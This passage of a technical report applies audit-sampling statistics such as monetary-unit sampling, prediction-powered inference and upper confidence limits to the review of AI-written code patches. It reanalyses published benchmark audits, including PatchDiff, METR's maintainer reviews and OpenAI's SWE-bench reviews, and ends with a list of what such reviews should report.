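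Auditors who care about money more than the number of invoices often use monetary-unit sampling. They pick dollars at a fixed interval from a random starting point and examine the invoice that contains each one. An invoice for $10,000 is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as one for $1,000. On the GAO's worksheet, each misstated invoice counts as the fraction by which it is misstated, so an invoice for $1,000 that should have been $750 counts as a quarter. The auditor adds these fractions, multiplies the sum by the interval, and adds any errors found in items examined in full.

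A team could do the same by giving each patch a score for the harm it would cause if it were wrong. Suppose 1,600 of the 2,000 patches score one point, 300 score ten and 100 score 50, for a total of 9,600 points. The team shuffles the list and picks every 160th point, which gives 60 patches to review.

| Harm score | Patches | Share of all points | Reviews, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 17% | 10 |
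| 10 | 300 | 31% | 19 |
| 50 | 100 | 52% | 31 |

If all 60 are correct, the upper limit is about 4.9% of the points, or 467. This limits the share of possible harm, but the share of wrong patches could be higher. If all 467 points came from minor patches, 23% of the batch would be wrong. But no more than nine of the patches that score 50 could be wrong. A simple random sample of 60 would include only about three of those patches. Any patch that scored above 160 would be certain to be selected.

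The harm scores are the weak point. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that this kind of sampling selects items in proportion to an upper bound on their error, and that financial auditors use the recorded value as that bound. An invoice recorded at $100 can't be overstated by more than $100. A patch has no such ceiling, and a one-line change to a settings file could bring down a whole service. If the team scores that change as one point, the limit will understate the possible harm.

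*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to audits in which an AI system has predicted how badly each transaction is misstated. The auditor chooses an interval width and a risk of error, such as 5 percentage points and 5%, and samples transactions until the interval for the misstated share of the money is that narrow. The interval comes from a confidence sequence built on bets, like the one described earlier, so the auditor can stop at any time. To reach the same precision with certainty, the auditor would have to examine transactions from the largest down until less than 5% of the value was left. In the patch example, that would take about 1,520 reviews.

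Ideally, a transaction's chance of selection is proportional to its value times its true misstatement, but nobody knows the true misstatement in advance. If the AI's predictions are known to be close, the auditor can use them instead. Otherwise, Shekhar and colleagues select by value alone and use the predictions only to adjust the interval. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely the predictions have matched the audit results so far. In their simulations, good predictions reduced the number of audits, and the method gradually stopped using bad ones. The interval was valid in both cases.

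Every patch must keep some chance of selection, however safe it looks. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* groups image labels into 300 combinations of label and camera station, and focuses its sampling on those likely to matter. But 40% of the selection probability depends only on how many items each group has left, so no group drops out, and the guarantee holds even if the guesses about which groups matter are wrong.

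### Adjusting the estimate with an AI reviewer

In two-phase sampling, a cheap, imperfect check covers many items, and people examine a random sample of them. An AI reviewer is cheap enough to check the whole batch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports an average cost of about 9.5 cents per review for Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, so reviewing 2,000 patches would cost about $190.

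Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of verdicts. Let ȳ be the share of the human sample that people judge wrong, f̄ the share of the same sample that the AI rejects, and F the share of the whole batch that the AI rejects. The estimate is

ȳ + b · (F − f̄).

If the sample has a higher share of rejected patches than the whole batch, it is probably worse than average, so the formula lowers the estimate. The original method sets b to 1. Later versions choose b from the data so that weak verdicts have less influence.

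Suppose the AI rejects 160 of the 2,000 patches (8%). A person reviews a random sample of 60 from the 2,000, including seven that the AI rejected (11.7%). The person finds four wrong patches (6.7%), three of them among the seven. With b set to 1, the estimate is 6.7% + 8% − 11.7% = 3.0%. This adjustment is too large because most of the patches the AI rejected are correct. A better value for b is the difference between the error rates of rejected and accepted patches in the sample, 3/7 − 1/53, or about 0.41. The estimate is then 5.2%, the same as the estimate from post-stratifying by the AI's verdict.

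The gain in precision depends on ρ², which here is the squared correlation between the AI's and the person's verdicts. Arawjo gives the effective sample size as

n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

for n human reviews in a batch of N. Arawjo's simulations suggest that a ρ² of at least 0.4 is worthwhile, since it makes each human review count as about one and a half, and that a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human reviews, with 15 as the minimum.

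If a team has already stratified by the AI's scores, also correcting the estimate adds very little. In Liu and colleagues' tests with ten score groups, even the best possible linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Grouping by score helped much more, since the error without it was 7% to 62% higher in tests of judging which of two answers people preferred. But the groups shouldn't be too small. When 100 reviews were spread over 40 groups, 30 of the groups got only two reviews each, and using 20 groups worked better.

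### How accurate are AI reviewers?

Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All 90 had passed the usual benchmark tests, but 55 failed stricter ones. At every effort setting, each model accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), Guo, Gu and colleagues tested a review system that combines static checks, automatically written tests and a small language model. It caught more wrong patches but also rejected two thirds of the correct ones.

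The value of ρ² for a new batch depends on its error rate. With s as the share of wrong patches the AI catches, f as the share of correct ones it rejects, and a as the share of all patches it rejects,

ρ² = p(1 − p)(s − f)² / (a(1 − a)).

The table applies this to a batch in which 5% of the patches are wrong.

| AI reviewer | Wrong patches caught | Correct patches rejected | ρ² | What 60 human reviews are worth |
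|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% | 0.15 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 53% | 6% | 0.14 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high effort | 51% | 9% | 0.09 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high effort | 49% | 11% | 0.06 | 64 |
| Guo and colleagues' system | 76% | 66% | 0.002 | 60 |

None of these reviewers reaches Arawjo's lower threshold of ρ² = 0.2, mainly because errors are rare. When an AI reviewer rejects even a small share of the correct patches, they outnumber the wrong ones it catches. At an error rate of 16.7%, ρ² for Opus at medium effort would be 0.26, and 60 reviews would give about the same precision as 80 without the AI. In a batch with 5% wrong, a reviewer that caught 80% of the wrong patches could reject no more than about 3.7% of the correct ones if ρ² were to reach 0.4.

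These values are rough. Opus rejected only two of 35 correct patches, so the true rate at which it rejects correct patches could plausibly be from 2% to 19%. ρ² would be 0.31 at the low end of that range and 0.03 at the high end. The models may also be better than they appear, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test may check something the task did not require. Two of the three researchers work for the maker of a tool that uses AI review, though their results are hardly favorable to it.

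An AI reviewer is much more useful for finding wrong patches than for estimating how many there are. In a batch with 100 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort would reject about 161 patches, of which 53 would actually be wrong. A person who read all 161 would find a wrong patch about every hour and a half, compared with every ten hours if they read patches at random. With Guo and colleagues' system, finding each wrong patch would take almost nine hours.

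### Why asking the same model again adds little

Taking the majority of ten verdicts from the same model helps less if its mistakes are correlated. Zhang and Martinez (2026) tested for this correlation in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, using seven open-weight models. Each model judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched the reference answer. On the balanced half of the benchmark, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design-effect formula, ten verdicts therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and no number of repeats could have raised that above two.

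Code review may be similar. Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches again at high effort, and no verdict changed. With 20 patches, the true rate of changes could be as high as 16%, but a model that misses a defect once will probably miss it again.

Treating repeated verdicts as independent can also make a judge look much better than it is. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard statistical model that assumes independence and estimates the judge's error rates without human labels. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset, the model's 95% interval for the share of bad answers the judge accepted missed the value based on human labels.

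Better evidence seems to help more than extra votes. When Guo and colleagues gave six reviewers the results of the official tests, two of them judged all 122 patches correctly. A team reviewing new work has no official tests, and automatically written ones are much weaker evidence. Only 30% of the patches that passed such a test were correct, barely above the 26% rate for all patches in the set.

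### What still holds if the AI's verdicts are bad

The team can keep a valid upper limit on the number of wrong patches by sampling the ones the AI accepts. Suppose the team reads all 161 rejected patches, fixes the wrong ones, and draws a random sample of 59 from the other 1,839. If all 59 are correct, at most 89 wrong patches remain, with 95% confidence. That limit doesn't depend on the AI's accuracy. If the AI had rejected patches at random, the team would have wasted about 80 hours, but the limit would be the same. If the team merged the 1,839 without checking a sample, it would have no limit, and about 47 of them would be wrong at Opus's error rates.

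Prediction-powered inference is similarly protected, because it measures the AI's errors on the human sample. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) derives confidence intervals for a stratified version without assuming anything about the automatic verdicts. If b is fixed in advance and the human sample is random, bad verdicts make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. Arawjo warns against adjusting the AI's instructions after looking at that sample, since the AI would then seem more accurate on those patches than on the rest.

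The method is less suitable for deciding whether to accept a batch. If every reviewed patch is correct, the calculated value of b is zero, and so is the usual standard error, as with the Wald interval. A team that finds no errors in its random sample should therefore report the Clopper–Pearson limit and use the AI's verdicts to choose which other patches to read.

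## What do published manual reviews of AI patches show when read as audit samples?

Few published reviews of AI patches support an upper limit on an error rate, mostly because the researchers read only patches or tasks that already looked suspicious. Two studies come close enough that we can apply the formulas from earlier sections. In both, the result depends more on what counts as a wrong patch than on how many patches people read. The rates below describe the models tested, many of them from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may differ.

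### PatchDiff's 77 reviews

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, studied the 877 plausible patches mentioned earlier, 68 of which failed when the researchers ran all the developers' tests. To look for other faults, they built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests on which a patch and the developer's fix behave differently. It found such tests for 260 patches. A difference isn't always an error, so the first author reviewed 77 of the 260 by hand and discussed the doubtful ones with a colleague. They classed 22 as incorrect, 4 as correct and 51 as uncertain.

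Half of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In one case, the math library SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a user switched off automatic evaluation. The patch removed the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted coordinates that were actually imaginary.

If the flagged patches that nobody read are wrong as often as the 77, about 74 of the 260 are wrong. Another 23 patches failed the developers' tests although PatchDiff hadn't flagged them. The estimate for the whole batch is therefore

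(260 × 22/77 + 23) / 877 ≈ 11%.

Wang and colleagues say this assumes incorrect patches are spread evenly among the flagged ones. They wouldn't need this assumption if the sample were random, but they don't report how they chose the 77. If they favored patches that were easy to understand, for example, the 22 could be too few or too many.

The estimate also treats every patch that passed both checks as correct. Wu and colleagues calculate that there were 594 of these, and nobody reviewed a sample of them. Some are identical to the developer's fix, but if 5% of the 594 were wrong, the estimated share of wrong patches in the batch would rise from 11% to 14.5%. If reviewers had checked 59 of the 594 at random and found them all correct, they could have concluded with 95% confidence that at most 27 of the 594 were wrong.

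Wang and colleagues give a margin of error of 9.39 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is the Wald margin for an error rate of 50%, reduced slightly because the 77 patches checked are a large share of the 260 flagged. The margin applies to the error rate among flagged patches, which was 28.6%, and equals 2.8 points as a share of all 877 patches. If the 77 were a random sample, the exact one-sided upper limit would be 95 wrong patches among the 260. Adding the other 23 gives 118, or 13.5% of the batch.

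The researchers could also have used the developers' test results, which had already shown that 45 of the 260 flagged patches were wrong. Only the other 215 then needed an estimate. The sample included 66 of those, and 11 were incorrect. Post-stratifying in this way raises the estimate to 11.8%.

### Patches that nobody can judge

The 51 uncertain patches matter far more than sampling error. Most reviews leave some patches uncertain, because a bug report rarely describes everything the program should do. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user tried to save a figure in a certain format. The model's patch let the user save the figure, but after loading it again, the program could no longer reach the canvas it had drawn the figure on. The developer's fix kept the canvas available. The bug report didn't specify whether that was necessary, so the reviewers couldn't tell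 whether the model's patch was wrong.

In tests of controls, an item that the auditor can't examine ordinarily counts as a deviation. The PCAOB's rule for tests of recorded amounts, in paragraph .25 of AS 2315, is more flexible. If treating all the unexamined items as misstated wouldn't change the auditor's conclusion, the auditor doesn't need to examine them. Otherwise, the auditor should consider other ways to get evidence about them.

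The PatchDiff estimate changes a great deal with the treatment of the 51.

| Treatment of the 51 uncertain patches | Wrong patches in the sample | Estimate for all 877 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 22 of 77 | 11% |
| Leave them out | 22 of 26 | 28% |
| Count them as wrong | 73 of 77 | 31% |

The published figure of 11% corresponds to the first row because it counts only patches that were certainly incorrect. The upper limit in the last row is just under 32%, so sampling error adds less than one percentage point, while moving from the first row to the last adds 20.

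Under the rule in paragraph .25, a team with a tolerable rate of 5% wouldn't need to determine whether the uncertain patches are correct, because the batch fails either way. If the tolerable rate were 20%, the batch would pass with a limit of 13.5% and fail with a limit of 32%, so the team would have to find out more, perhaps by asking the projects' maintainers what the software should do.

The 31% is a cautious figure for deciding whether to accept the batch, but probably a poor estimate of how many patches are wrong. When an invoice is missing, the auditor can't see whether anyone approved it, but the PatchDiff reviewers could see exactly what each uncertain patch did and were unsure only about what the program was supposed to do. If patches are judged against the stated requirement, many of the 51 uncertain patches may be correct.

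Counting every unjudged patch as wrong can also mislead a team comparing two models. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, describes two tools that each propose a different unjudged patch for the same bug. Counting both patches as wrong makes the tools tie, although either could be better. Nafis instead calculates the smallest and largest difference between the tools that the unknown verdicts allow. In an archive of 55,466 candidate patches, one method for choosing patches won all 16 comparisons under the usual convention of counting unjudged patches as wrong, but the known verdicts settled only 12.

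More testing can't always settle the patches whose correctness is unknown, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is right. If two tools tie when every unknown patch counts as wrong, neither can rank higher until someone shows that at least one of those patches is correct.

### METR's maintainer reviews

In 2026, the evaluation group METR published a study of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without being told who or what had written each one. Five models wrote the patches, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. According to METR's counts for each model, 265 of the patches passed the tests.

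There is no sampling error for those 265 patches because the maintainers reviewed every usable patch that passed, much as Team Atlanta reviewed all 630 of its patches. A patch counted as a deviation if the maintainer would have requested changes because it didn't work, broke other code or was badly written.

In METR's main result, the share of attempts that maintainers would merge was on average 24.2 percentage points below the share that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points.

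Together, the two gaps reveal the underlying rates. If T is the share of attempts that passed the tests and M is the share that maintainers would merge, then

T − M = 34.9 and T − M/0.68 = 24.2.

Solving these gives about 58% for T and 23% for M. The maintainers would therefore have merged about 39% of the test-passing patches and requested changes to the rest.

METR's adjustment is equivalent to the Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier. It treats the 32% of human patches that the maintainers turned down as f, the share of good patches that a reviewer wrongly rejects, and assumes that they never merge a bad one. The corrected share of unacceptable patches is then

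(61% − 32%) / (100% − 32%) ≈ 42%.

This is reasonable if the maintainers judged good patches from both sources equally strictly. But they may have recognized some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, in which case 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

The 68% is also an estimate from a small sample, 32 of 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 81%. The adjusted gap would be about 15 points at the low end of that interval and about 30 at the high end. METR says its confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. Including it would widen the margin on the average gap from about 5 points to about 8.

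Both the 61% and the 42% include patches that were rejected only for their style, so neither is the share of patches that are incorrect. METR also tried a looser standard, under which a patch passes if the maintainer considers it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted gap then falls to 23.8 points, which means about 41% of the test-passing AI patches still fell short. About 15% of the human ones also fell short.

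### How far METR's result extends

METR's confidence intervals matter only for conclusions about other patches. They come from a bootstrap that resamples individual patches, which treats five attempts at the same issue as independent. If those attempts cluster as strongly as the ones in Team Atlanta's review, where ρ was between 0.18 and 0.79, the design effect for groups of five would be between 1.7 and 4.2, and the standard error of the gap would rise from 2.7 points to between 3.5 and 5.5. METR could have allowed for this by resampling whole issues.

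The choice of projects is a bigger problem. METR recruited maintainers by cold email, and the study covers the three of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects whose maintainers agreed to take part. The models' test scores on these 95 issues were close to their scores on all 500, which suggests the issues were of typical difficulty, but test scores don't show whether the maintainers' strictness was typical.

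The results also vary widely between the three projects. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so nobody can tell whether the models did worse on pytest or its reviewer was stricter. Even if the three projects were a random sample from a large number of projects, a 95% interval for the average gap would run from about −4 to 61 points. METR has strong evidence of a gap in the projects it studied, but very little evidence of how large the gap is in other projects.

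### Samples chosen because something looked wrong

Auditors sometimes examine a few transactions only to understand how a company operates. The PCAOB says its sampling guidance doesn't apply to this kind of work. Several well-known reviews of coding benchmarks similarly explain how tests and patches go wrong, but can't be used to estimate how often.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, each checked by at least six engineers. OpenAI chose these tasks because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 runs. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of those, the tests required details of the original fix, such as the name of a new function that wasn't in the task description. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

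The unit here is a task, not a patch. The 59.4% can't be applied to the other 362 tasks, because models are more likely to fail a task if its tests are unfair. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed, but it sets no useful upper limit on the number of flawed tasks, because none of the other 362 could have been selected. Some may well have flawed tests that o3 passed anyway. OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and in one case the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the project's release notes. If the engineers had also reviewed 59 random tasks from the 362 and found no flaws, they could have put the total number of flawed tasks at no more than 98 (19.6%).

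METR's and OpenAI's results can both be right, even though they may seem to contradict each other. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR didn't select these patches at random, and OpenAI deliberately looked at tasks where unfair tests were likely.

OpenAI later audited a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 tasks, and engineers judged 249 of those broken. The company reports this as 34.1% of the whole benchmark, while its earlier figure of 59.4% was a share of the audited tasks only. Calculated the same way, the earlier and later audits found flaws in 16.4% and 34.1% of all tasks, or in 59.4% and 87.1% of the tasks that people reviewed. The 34.1% is a minimum because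 the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter passed. For comparison, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a project that collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks from the same 731, a count that depends on which problems people chose to report.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). Two of the researchers then read 100 of the rejected patches and attributed 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that missed unusual cases. Those proportions may help a team decide what its reviewers should look for, but they don't show whether the 19.8% figure is accurate, because the sample includes none of the 8,857 patches that passed the new tests.

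Yu and colleagues also inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 of them required details of the developer's fix. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is a share of tasks, and a team would want to know the share of rejected patches that were correct. If Yu and colleagues had left those 53 tasks out instead of repairing their tests, the number of rejected patches would have been 1,683, so 23% of the rejections depend on the repairs.

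The newer *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the same kind of selection. A researcher read every agent-written patch that automated security checks had flagged. Reading all of them removes sampling error for the flagged patches, but it can't reveal a vulnerability that the checks missed.

### Random draws in late 2026

The closest thing to an audit of the SWE-ABS verdicts is a by-product of Shen and colleagues' test of AI reviewers. They needed reliable labels, so they randomly drew 60 Django patches that the stronger tests had rejected and 30 that had passed, with no more than one patch per task in each group. AI agents and the three researchers then checked every label against seven written rules. They found that eight of the 60 rejected patches were correct and three of the 30 accepted ones were wrong.

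These two groups can serve as strata. The stronger tests had rejected 16.7% of the 6,973 Django patches that passed the original ones. If 52 in 60 of the rejected patches and 3 in 30 of the accepted ones are wrong, the overall error rate is

0.167 × 52/60 + 0.833 × 3/30 ≈ 23%.

More than a third of the wrong patches would then be among those that the stronger tests had accepted. That part of the estimate rests on only three patches. The 95% upper limit for three in 30 is 23.9%, which would raise the overall rate to about 34%. The 30 accepted patches also came only from tasks for which SWE-ABS had strengthened the tests, so they may not be typical. The estimate again depends on the standard for correctness, because many of the 52 patches failed tests for behavior that the task may not have required.

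In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), two researchers reviewed refused pull requests from AI agents. For each kind of change that projects accepted less often, they read 20 chosen at random, with at most one from any repository. The limit keeps one unusual repository from dominating the sample, but it also gives a pull request from a busy repository a smaller chance of selection. The sample can explain refusals, but it can't give an error rate for agents' work because it leaves out merged pull requests. Even a refused patch may be correct, because a rejection can reflect workflow constraints, as *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* points out.

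### The reviews side by side

| Review | Batch | What people reviewed | Deviation | Result | Upper limit for the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 test-passing patches | 77 of 260 flagged patches | Breaks the stated requirement or other behavior | 22 wrong, 51 uncertain | 13.5%, or 32% with uncertain ones as wrong, if all unflagged patches that passed the developers' tests are correct |
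| METR | 265 test-passing patches from three projects | All of them | Maintainer would request changes | About 61% | The same 61%, as there is no sampling error |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 500 tasks | 138 that o3 didn't solve consistently | Flawed tests or description | 82 tasks | None, but at least 16.4% |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 731 tasks | 286 flagged tasks | Broken task | 249 tasks | None, but at least 34.1% |
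| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 test-passing patches | 100 of 2,184 rejected patches | None; reviewers sorted errors by cause | 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes, 18 others | None |
| Shen and colleagues | 6,973 test-passing Django patches | Random draws of 60 rejected and 30 accepted patches | Breaks the requirement or differs from the developer's fix | 55 of 90 wrong | About 34%, if the samples are typical |

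### What a review should report

Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record for studies of automated repair. It includes the number of patches left after each filter, the number of uncertain verdicts and the cost of checking. A review that is meant to support an upper limit should also let an outsider recompute that limit. It should report:

- which model, prompt and tasks produced the batch, and how many patches remained after each filter
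- how the reviewers drew the sample, including the random seed, any strata and the number of patches per task and repository
- the planned sample size, acceptance number and stopping rule, with any later changes
- the written rule for a wrong patch, and whether it covers style
- the numbers of wrong, correct and undecided patches, with the upper limit calculated both with and without the undecided ones as deviations
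- how many people judged each patch, how often they disagreed, and how they did on patches already known to be wrong or correct
- the one-sided upper limit, the formula behind it, and the exact list of patches it covers
- the hours that the review took
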